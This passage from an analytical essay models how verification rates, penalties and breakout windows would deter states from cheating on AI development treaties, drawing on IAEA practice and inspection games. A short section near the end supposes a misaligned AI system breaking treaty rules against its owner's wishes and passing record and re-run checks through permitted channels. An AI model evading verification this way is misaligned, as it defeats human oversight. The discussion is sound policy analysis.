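When a finding comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the race, so the cheater gets R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. On average, a breakout pays (1 − d)T + dR, and complying pays C. Complying is at least as good when

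d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

which means that monitoring intensity has to satisfy

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

In the example, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

This is the deterrence threshold G/(G + L) in different notation. The gain from an undetected breakout is G = T − C = 0.7, and the loss from detection is L = C − R = 1.5. This version of the formula, in which a detected cheater forfeits its gain, is the right one because a timely response puts the two countries back on equal terms.

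In this model, a country caught cheating loses the value of the agreement, which ends when the other country restarts. Nobody has to impose a fine or find a deposit or sanction that a government would accept, but the threat works only if the other country would restart. In the example it would, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. If waiting had the higher payoff, the cheater would lose nothing by being caught, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

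A 32% chance of detection also means a country that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Gan accepts this because the threshold is only meant to make an attempt not worth the risk. Gan gives a separate formula for governments that want to limit the chance that a breakout succeeds.

The model assumes that every finding is true and that both sides see it. If a compliant country had a 10% chance of being wrongly exposed within the same 12 months, and its rival restarted in response, the threshold would rise from 32% to 39%, using the same correction for false alarms as for workload audits.

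### What both sides would pay

Each country pays for monitoring in advance, and the price in the example is 27 per unit of m. A country will sign only if the agreement leaves it better off than racing, so it will pay at most C − R, or 1.5. That sets an upper bound:

m ≤ (C − R)/27 = 0.056 findings a month

Over 12 months, this gives a detection probability of about 49%. An agreement can therefore work at any probability between 32% and 49%, and both countries would choose 32% because it costs least.

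With a 90% confidence target, both countries would prefer racing to the agreement. The target requires 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. For the agreement to be worthwhile at 90%, monitoring would have to cost less than a third of the assumed amount.

A lower detection target also reduces the number of random checks needed. That number is proportional to −ln(1 − d), where d is the target chance of detection. The expression equals 2.30 for a 90% chance and 0.38 for a 32% chance, so lowering the target from 90% to 32% for the same run cuts the number of checks to about a sixth. In Shavit's example, the 6,340 inspections would fall to about 1,055. If the secret programme kept the same number of chips busy for 12 months, inspectors could spread these checks over the year, at about 88 a month.

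By Shavit's estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, one inspector could do that work, while the 90% target would need six or seven. No government would abandon a treaty over the cost of so few inspectors. If monitoring costs as much as Gan assumes, most of the expense must come from something other than sampling known chips, such as searching for secret data centres or building facilities that both sides trust.

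Gan's model counts only the resources used for monitoring, so it leaves out another possible burden, lost secrecy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often weakens a country's security by revealing its secrets. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) expect this to matter less for an agreement limited to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, because a state could keep the computers it uses for military AI away from the large training sites that inspectors visit. For states that could not keep them separate, the model would understate the burden of monitoring.

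### Why the window shrinks

The 12-month window comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that American AI is four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI. It estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the US stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and there would be less left to copy as the gap narrowed.

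Gan models this by having the follower advance at its own research speed, a, and also close a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is g, and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δg/a)

months. During a pause that both countries respect, g doesn't change, but both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can do research faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a doubles every year. Putting a doubled a into the formula shortens a 12-month catch-up to about eight months. The full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up itself, gives 8.6.

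The threshold stays at 32% throughout, but reaching it in a shorter window takes more intensive monitoring, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Highest detection probability both would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 38% |
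| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 27% |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 the agreement is no longer worth the monitoring it requires. The lower and upper bounds on m meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.89 months long. From then on, no level of monitoring both deters a breakout and leaves the two countries better off than racing, even though their visible lead and lag are the same as on the first day.

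That date depends heavily on how much monitoring costs and how long the other country takes to restart after a finding. The table gives the last month in which the agreement still works.

| Price of monitoring | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (half) | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| 27 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| 54 (double) | never works | never works | never works |

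From month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, too little time is left for a breakout to succeed before development restarts, so the model no longer applies.

If computing power doubled every three months instead of the assumed six, the agreement would stop working at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. The six-month assumption fits Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which finds that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. A country's total computing power might grow at closer to this slower rate, which would make the agreement last longer.

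Governments could also limit the number of chips. In Gan's equations, the window stops shrinking if the follower's research capacity stops growing. A forum post from September 2026, *AI breakout time*, proposes designing a pause around this idea. Its model is the former Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The pause would keep any cheater two to three years from dangerous AI. If progress elsewhere shortened that time, the pause's overseers would lower the cap on chips or order the destruction of the strongest models. A window that long would allow much lighter monitoring than a 12-month window does.

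More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the assumed price, no agreement would work, even at the start.

The follower must also worry about a breakout by the leader. Gan holds the follower's time to respond constant at 12 months. If growing computing power shortened that time in the same way as it speeds up a leader's first year of full-speed progress, the agreement would stop working at month 12.4.

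The window also rests on the assumption that a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for 36 months does overtake the leader. But the leader then restarts with far more research capacity and still wins the race to AI that outperforms top human experts. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable even when the follower later loses that race, perhaps because the follower can use the lead to threaten or attack the leader before the leader recovers.

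An agreement can work for longer if it makes cooperation safer. Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under the agreement would fall by about a third if inspectors also verified that the follower did as much safety research as the leader. Cooperation would then be worth slightly more and a breakout would be less tempting, so the agreement would work until month 25.5.

All these dates come from a game with a single round of decisions. The countries choose at one review date, a country that breaks out cannot reverse that decision, and nobody renegotiates. Gan calculates later dates by setting up the same game again with a shorter window. If the countries expected to renew the agreement many times, each would have more to lose by ending it, so less monitoring might be enough.

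### How much is control worth?

The value of strategic control, Z, has the most influence over whether a breakout is tempting. Gan sets it at 4 but says that no evidence guides this choice, or the value of 1 placed on survival, and therefore does not call either one an estimate. Keeping everything else in the example the same, the gain from a breakout is G = 0.35Z − 0.7, and the loss from detection is L = 0.9 + 0.15Z. The deterrence threshold is then

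(0.35Z − 0.7)/(0.5Z + 0.2)

| Value of control Z | Gain G | Loss L | Deterrence threshold | Highest detection probability both would pay for over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 32% | 49% |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 50% | 61% |
| 20 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 62% | 82% |

As Z grows further, the threshold levels off near 70%, because a country that values control highly also has more to lose from a dangerous race in which it might get only half. For the same reason, such a country would pay more for monitoring, and a 90% target becomes affordable once Z reaches about 29.

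At Z = 2, the threshold is 0% because a breakout is worth exactly as much as cooperation. But when Z is below about 2.67, a country that discovered a breakout would rather wait than restart, because half of the control would not be worth the cost and risk of racing. So between 2 and 2.67, breaking out is worth slightly more than complying, and no monitoring can deter it. Gan's model excludes these cases through the assumption that racing is always better than waiting. Under this assumption, the threshold can be anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

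The result also depends on the share of control each side expects to get in a race. If the follower expected 40% instead of 50%, its threshold would rise from 32% to 43%, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

An earlier model gives a similarly sensitive result. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study treaties enforced by an extra security processor attached to each AI chip. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0, and find that an agreement is stable when

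value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a country would cheat only if cheating gave it at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. Aarne and Petrie think 1.5 is reasonable, but they add that a state might put the value between 2 and 10 if it valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. In Gan's example, sole control and survival together can never be worth more than twice what a country has when control is shared equally, so the model does not cover most of that range.

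Katzke and Futerman doubt that winning a race to superintelligence would be worth much, because they think the race would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy even in the winning country. They argue that each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, so verification would mainly need to reassure them and could be far from perfect. Gan's example supports their view if the risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone is above 34%, instead of the assumed 20%. A breakout is then worth less than cooperation even with Z at 4.

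Gan also replaced the example's risks with those from the wider simulation, in which one developer going at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A race between the two countries then carries an 80% risk, and a completed 36-month pause only 2.3%. At first the leader would rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement then works until month 10.4. If the simulation starts from a 25% risk instead, the threat is believable from the beginning, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. With the same value of control and price of monitoring, the agreement therefore works for almost 19 months with the example's original risks, about four months with the 75% risk, and a few days with the 25% risk.

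## Whether the gain and the penalty can be estimated

Gan's gain and loss are assumptions, but most of the other proposals set a rate without stating either.

| Proposal | What the verifier samples | Rate or target | Stated gain | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chips | 90% chance of finding a chip from the run | None | None |
| Jin and colleagues | Blocks of a fine-tuning job | 1% of blocks, or a 65% chance if a tenth are altered | None, only the smallest change worth making | Lost trust, without a figure |
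| Zhao and colleagues | Stages of a paid training job | Calculated from gain and penalty; one stage is enough in the simplest case | Saved computing costs and a better chance of finishing first | The reward and any deposit |
| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | Logged records | 95% confidence in a limit on the violating share | None | None |
| Gan | Nothing specific; findings come at random moments | 32% within 12 months | 0.7, if survival is worth 1 | 1.5 |

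Only the paid training jobs have a gain and a penalty that anyone can look up.

### Reading the rates backwards

A rate chosen without G and L still implies something about them. If a cheater forfeits its gain when caught, a detection probability d deters it as long as G is below L × d/(1 − d). If it keeps the gain, G has to be below dL. A cheater might also keep only a share s of the gain, for example by copying a half-trained model before inspectors arrive. Cheating then doesn't pay if

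G < dL / (1 − d(1 − s))

The table gives the largest gain that each rate deters, as a multiple of L.

| Detection probability | Cheater keeps nothing | Keeps a tenth | Keeps half | Keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Shavit) | 9 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 65% (Jin and colleagues) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 32% (Gan) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Shavit's 90% detection rate deters anyone who values the model at less than nine times the penalty if a caught cheater loses the model, but only at less than 0.9 times the penalty if the cheater keeps a copy. Raising the rate from 32% to 90% takes six times as many checks. For a given penalty, that raises the limit on the model's value about 19-fold if the cheater loses the model, but less than threefold if it keeps a copy.

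The 65% applies only if the provider alters a tenth of the blocks, and the same ten checks deter much less if it alters fewer.

To know whether a given rate of spot checks deters cheating, the verifier therefore needs a rough estimate of G/L and of how much the cheater would keep. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate these for a government.

### What treaty drafts threaten

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted one of the most detailed AI treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOPs. Its overview lists sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting the development of superintelligence as enforcement tools, but doesn't give a detection rate for any of them.

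For a cap that low, the number of inspections needed depends heavily on the penalty. By Shavit's formula, a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^24 FLOPs among 20 million H100s takes about 1.5 million inspections a year. If a cheater who was caught would forfeit its gain and also lose nine times that amount, about 70,000 a year would be enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues rely less on sampling than Shavit does. They would ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites and give inspectors continuing access to those sites.

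*Article IX* of MIRI's treaty text, from If Anyone Builds It, requires each country to penalise its own researchers for banned research, with penalties that are "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and also "a sufficient deterrent". These aims can conflict. If the research is worth $1 million to a company, which keeps the results even when caught, and the authorities catch one case in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 million to deter the company, however minor the violation.

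The AI Futures Project recommends a more drastic penalty in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Under its Plan A, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and if the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing capacity the other has built since the deal began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would hold kill switches for the other's new chips. The US would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China its own in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The penalty is meant to make progress reversible, and the plan's introduction does not derive it from a detection rate.

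Specialists in verification tend to leave penalties to others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets enforcement aside as a separate subject. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that report proposes re-running "some fraction" of the logged work. Someone would have to combine the work on verification with the work on penalties before a treaty could rely on deterrence.

### Would anyone carry out the penalty?

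Fred Iklé, an American strategist, raised this problem for nuclear arms control in his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?* He argued that a government thinking of breaking a treaty fears how other countries will respond, and that detection alone will not deter it. If those countries would do nothing, L is close to zero even when detection is certain.

In Gan's main example, the rival restarts its own programme after a finding because it does better by racing than by waiting. A real government might hesitate. To deter a breakout, the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of a restart after a finding has to reach 32%. A rival that would restart only half the time therefore has to detect 64% of breakouts, which takes 2.6 times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for a detection probability above 49%, so the agreement fails unless the rival is at least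 65% likely to restart.

There are reasons to expect states to hesitate before imposing the penalty. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, argues that China has a history of using its national power to stop trading partners from enforcing agreements against it, though trade disputes are a loose guide to a treaty on which both sides think their survival depends. The US gives way to pressure too. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips. Destroying most new data centres, and probably the factories that could replace them, would meet far stronger resistance than export controls did.

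Forethought, a research organisation, also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence counts against Plan A. Fear of retaliation stops a country from launching nuclear weapons, but under Plan A it could stop a country from punishing a cheater, because the cheater would destroy the punisher's data centres in return.

The threat is weaker coming from China than from the US. In the plan's scenario for 2040, China has about half as much computing power as the US. Both countries also keep older chips in storage, out of each other's reach, and the US has ten times as many. If the US cheated and China carried out the threat, China would fall from half of America's computing power to a tenth. If China cheated, the US could carry out the threat and come out further ahead, although at enormous economic cost.

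The penalty also depends on other governments believing the finding. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. A cheater that thinks its rivals will be cautious for this reason may expect a small penalty even if the finding is correct.

### What the cheater keeps

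A cheater may keep its gain even if the penalty destroys its data centres. Forethought describes a cheater that keeps copying its model and research findings to a safe place throughout a secret project. When its rival strikes, the cheater loses its chips but starts the race to rebuild with a lead.

The controls on outgoing data that Cankaya proposes would make copying a large model impractically slow, but they would be less effective at containing ideas. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte description of a better training method could be sent out in a little over two hours, and engineers could also remember it. A cheater could therefore keep more of the gain after detection if the advantage lies in the training method rather than in the model's weights, which take up far more storage.

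### What a lead is worth

People who agree on how much hardware a secret project would have can still disagree about how much it would gain. In *additional research for plan a*, a commenter cites a median estimate that a secret project would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. In a month, that many chips could perform almost eight times the computation used to train Grok 4. The commenter feared that this might be enough to create superintelligence. A defender of the plan noted that it lets legitimate projects grow mainly by adding chips, because chips, unlike methods, don't spread to secret projects. On that view, the secret project falls steadily further behind.

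The gain also depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan considers two countries with equal AI, where any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement works at the assumed price of monitoring. If nine months' worth is needed, an agreement works until month 5.7 of the pause, and if 18 months' worth is needed, it works until month 22.8. Nobody has observed a decisive lead in AI, so there is no data for choosing among these three thresholds.

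Even the sign of G is in dispute. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to superintelligence to end badly for the winner too, in which case a well-informed government would gain nothing by cheating. AI Futures Project also expects the current race to end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, but thinks company leaders understand this and continue because they trust themselves more than their rivals. A leader who reasons that way may expect a large gain from cheating.

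The gain from cheating may grow while a treaty is in force. Plan A pauses software progress but lets the number of chips increase, and Forethought calculates that total computing power would be about 100 times higher by 2033. If the deal broke down then, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would happen 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. A rate of spot checks high enough to deter cheating in the treaty's first year could be far too low by 2033.

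### Who decides, and what they believe

A leader who decides to cheat may not suffer most of the loss, because sanctions fall largely on the population, but may get most of the benefit of a secret advantage. If the leader bears a tenth of the total loss L and gets the whole gain, a 90% detection rate deters cheating only when the gain is below 0.9L, even if detection removes the gain.

Personal penalties would help deter companies. *local detours on a narrow path* describes a proposal, *A Narrow Path*, under which national regulators could prosecute individuals, revoke licences permanently and dissolve companies. The paper doubts that this would work in China, where regulators are not independent of the government. The same problem arises wherever a government orders the violation itself, because it would have to prosecute people for obeying its own orders.

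Deterrence also depends on the cheater's own estimates of d, G and L, which may differ from the verifier's. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that a prover could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise attacks on it in secret. Suppose the checks catch 90% of ordinary violations, but the prover thinks it has a trick that cuts its chance of being caught to a tenth of that, or 9%. The checks then deter it only if it expects to gain less than about a tenth of L.

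The verifier might never learn that its published rate no longer deterred cheating. In the draft's defence, an attack has to get past every layer at once, and the false evidence must also survive better tests in future. A prover that takes these requirements seriously will have less confidence in its rehearsals.

### Using limits instead of estimates

These arguments show that G and L are hard to estimate precisely, but deterrence requires only an upper limit on G/L. If detection removes the gain, the number of random checks needed is about

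ln(1 + G/L) / q

where q is the violating share. The logarithm makes this forgiving. With a violating share of 1%, the verifier needs 239 checks if the gain is ten times the loss, 460 if it is 100 times and 688 if it is 1,000 times. Underestimating the gain tenfold can be corrected with about 230 more checks.

But extra checks don't help against a cheater that avoids all of them. If there is a 5% chance that a secret run uses only unlisted chips, the detection probability can't rise above 95%, and no number of checks will deter a cheater whose gain is more than 19 times its loss if caught. The earlier formula also fails if the cheater keeps its gain even when caught. The verifier then needs 69 checks when the gain is half the loss, 230 when it is 90% of the loss and 459 when it is 99%, and no number is enough once the gain equals the loss.

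Some treaty terms would limit what a cheater could do, and therefore limit G. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOPs. A limit on the share of missing chips is less reassuring. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has 20 million H100s, the remaining 1.5% could still do more computing in a month than it took to train Grok 4.

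An upper limit is only useful if it is realistic. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) uses the history of nuclear verification to argue against planning for the worst case. A government that assumes any successful cheating will lead to permanent control of the world can always justify demanding more checks, and may never sign. In Gan's main example, a 70% detection rate is enough no matter how highly a government values control, as long as its rival would restart.

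### Catching the run early

Faster detection helps where more checks can't, because it reduces the share of the gain that a caught cheater keeps. At a detection rate of 90%, cutting that share from 100% to 10% lets the verifier deter cheating when the gain is up to 4.7 times the loss, rather than 0.9 times.

Some detection methods are very fast. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) detected hidden training in a median of 3.0 seconds by measuring the electric current supplied to a chip, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If every chip in a fleet of 200,000 raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 22,000 false alarms an hour. They could not treat each alarm as a violation, but they could use the alarms to decide which records to examine first.

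Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy, according to David (in Somerville)'s *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). A treaty signed today would therefore probably shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Shutting them down would make early detection easier, since inspectors would only have to notice that a data centre was running, but it would also make the treaty much more expensive.

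Early detection works best when the gain builds up over weeks or months, as in a large training run, and works badly if a short burst of computing is enough. On Forethought's figures, by 2040 an intelligence explosion could take about a day if Plan A were broken, so a response that took several days would come too late. Speed also makes no difference for chips that nobody monitors.

### Agreeing on the penalty in advance

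Governments can do more in advance to settle doubts about whether a penalty will follow. A paid prover's deposit settles them completely, and kill switches are the closest equivalent between states. *5 plan a scenarios* discusses a looser option, in which each side accepts in advance that the other may take strong action if it sees steps towards superintelligence.

Agreeing in advance does not settle who decides that a violation has happened. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how the two countries could watch and destroy each other's computers, but contains no actual decision procedures. Forethought suggests removing the choice by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but it would make false alarms disastrous. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the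 chance of bombing the data centres by mistake within ten years would be nearly 10%. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by one of the plan's authors, already rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than a secret project.

A smaller penalty that a rival would want to carry out may therefore deter better than a devastating one. If detection removes the gain and the detection rate is 90%, the penalty only has to exceed a ninth of the gain, which sanctions agreed in advance might achieve. If the cheater keeps the gain, the penalty has to exceed about 1.1 times the gain. For a government that expects a finished model to bring it lasting dominance, perhaps only war would be a large enough penalty, and the model might protect the government from that too.

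### AI systems that don't fear exposure

All of this assumes that the cheater is a government or a company. A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that a misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might break the rules while its owner was trying to comply. Deterrence works only if the cheater cares what happens after it is caught, and such a system may not. If L is zero, the deterrence threshold is 100%, which no random sample can reach.

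Checks could still catch the system, so a confidence target makes more sense here than a deterrence threshold. The owner would also have good reason to help, unlike a government hiding its own violation. But the reader pointed out that a system acting through permitted channels could leave records that match their hashes and pass a re-run, because the computation took place as recorded. The verifier would have to examine what the system did, as well as whether the records were accurate, to catch it.

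## Setting a rate without knowing the payoffs

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades without knowing what a government would gain from a secret bomb. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA calls the deterrent effect of its inspections "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects only that better detection will deter more. It plans inspections around how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should notice the loss, and what chance of failing to detect it is acceptable.

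### How the IAEA decides how many items to check

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into metal bomb parts if it already had the factories and had rehearsed the work. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA used conversion times to set targets for how soon inspectors should detect a theft.

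| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target for detection (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

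For separated plutonium, the target time is longer than the conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next inspection.

To decide how many items to check, the IAEA divides the significant quantity by the average amount in each item. This gives r, the smallest number of items a state would have to empty. If inspectors check n of N items, each emptied item escapes the sample with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all r escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of a miss, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

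n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

Suppose a store holds 400 cans, each with half a kilogram of plutonium. A state would have to empty 16 cans to get 8 kg. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must check 54 cans. For a 50% chance they must check 17, and for a 20% chance only six. The IAEA commonly uses these three detection probabilities. If each can held 4 kg, the state would have to empty only two, and inspectors would need to check 274 for a 90% chance.

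The state could instead take 50 grams from each of 160 cans. Six random checks would then have about a 95% chance of picking a can with material missing, but only a precise measurement would detect the loss. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between quick tests for empty items and slower tests for small shortfalls. A verifier that re-runs training segments faces a similar problem when a prover keeps each change below the tolerance.

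In 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA its first numerical goals. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Nobody derived the goals from a state's gain or loss, but like Shavit's 90%, they imply how large the gain can be relative to the loss before deterrence fails. If a state that is caught forfeits the material, a 20% chance of detection deters it only when its gain is less than a quarter of its loss, while a 90% chance deters it when its gain is less than nine times its loss.

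### From one rule for every state to a plan for each

Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA wrote its Safeguards Criteria, which set how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. The criteria applied equally to every state because the IAEA assumed it could not rule out any state's ability to turn stolen material into a bomb.

In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered nuclear work at undeclared sites in some states, which checks at declared sites could not have found. The IAEA then began to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole, and it now writes a plan for each state. The plan takes account of six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting and its cooperation with inspectors, but not what its government might gain from a bomb. When the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could acquire bomb material, it also does not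 judge whether the state intends to use them.

This system still uses some fixed numbers. The significant quantities are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions, and an individual plan can still set a target probability for detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. In states without such a plan, inspectors still mainly follow the Criteria. The detection rate can therefore vary from state to state, but the variation reflects capability and access.

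At some fuel plants, the IAEA combines random timing with a form of commitment by the operator. The operator regularly files its operating data in an electronic "mailbox", and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the data with what is at the plant.

### What inspection games add

Inspection games model the choice of a rate as a contest between an inspector and a party that can plan around the inspections. In the simplest version, the inspector's best rate is the same deterrence threshold, G/(G + L), because at that rate the other party is indifferent between cheating and complying. A game can show how a rational violator would respond to a rate, but the inspector still has to supply the violator's payoffs.

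Games are more useful for deciding when to inspect. In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. The other party can count the visits and wait until the inspector has used them up. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends this game to different penalties and repeated violations. With m inspections left for n months, the inspector should inspect in the first month with probability

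p = S(n − 1, m − 1)/S(n, m), where S(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) k^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to m

Here k is L/G, the penalty as a multiple of the gain, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i months out of n. The table applies the formula to a year with three or seven inspections and a party that wants to cheat once.

| Penalty (L/G) | Chance of inspecting in the first month, with three inspections | Cheater's average gain, with three | Cheater's average gain, with seven |
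|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 × G | 0.42 × G |
| 1 | 22% | 0.55 × G | 0.10 × G |
| 9 | 9% | 0.07 × G | less than 0.0001 × G |

As the penalty rises, the inspector does better to save inspections for later, because even a small chance of a visit will deter cheating. An inspector who knows nothing about the penalty can assume it is zero. The formula then reduces to m/n, which means choosing the months uniformly at random. The inspector can therefore schedule a given number of inspections without knowing any payoffs, but this method doesn't determine how many inspections to demand.

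von Stengel also shows that the inspector can manage with less information than one might expect. The best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other party plans, what each is worth, or whether an earlier one succeeded. It depends only on the ratio k, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. That condition may not hold for an AI treaty. If the sanctions for a huge forbidden run were the same as for a small one, k would be lower for the huge run.

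Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, emphasise that the inspector can also gain an advantage by announcing a random schedule and committing to it. When both sides choose in secret, the inspected party sometimes cheats. Von Stengel finds that if the inspector commits first, the inspected party complies as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reach a similar result for checks that can raise false alarms, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

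Commitment does not help once the inspections have run out. A verifier could avoid running out by deciding each month independently whether to inspect, with no yearly limit. If the penalty for cheating is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of inspection each month removes any expected profit, and inspectors make only 1.2 visits a year on average. With a limit of three inspections a year, a cheater can still expect a small profit, but governments that worry about spying tend to want a limit.

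### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would need to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

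Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that neither number came from seismology. Each was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, since every visit offered reassurance to one side and a chance to spy on the other. Dresher's game could not have settled the matter either. Three inspections with a penalty of nine times the gain leave a cheater with about as little as seven inspections with a penalty equal to the gain, so the choice depends on a penalty that nobody could state. (The game is also only a rough model of a test ban, in which inspectors would have followed up particular tremors.)

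Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that governments decide politically, within technical limits, what counts as "adequate" verification. Instruments have measurable detection limits and false-alarm rates, which narrow the range of reasonable positions. Governments then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and opponents of a treaty can exploit that decision. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and both sides of the test ban debate had genuine technical arguments about this risk. Opponents assumed that muffling a test would be easy and treated the possibility as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work.

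For AI, Daley expects a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. Better analysis can make this worse, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the monitoring data.

A political settlement still requires a government to judge payoffs, but its own rather than its rival's. Washington would need to know what Beijing expects to gain by cheating in order to calculate a deterrence threshold. Before accepting a 10% chance of a miss, it needs to decide how much harm a missed run would do to the United States. That harm is also uncertain, but a government is better placed to judge its own tolerance for risk than its rival's ambitions.

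### Assurance and the risk of discovery

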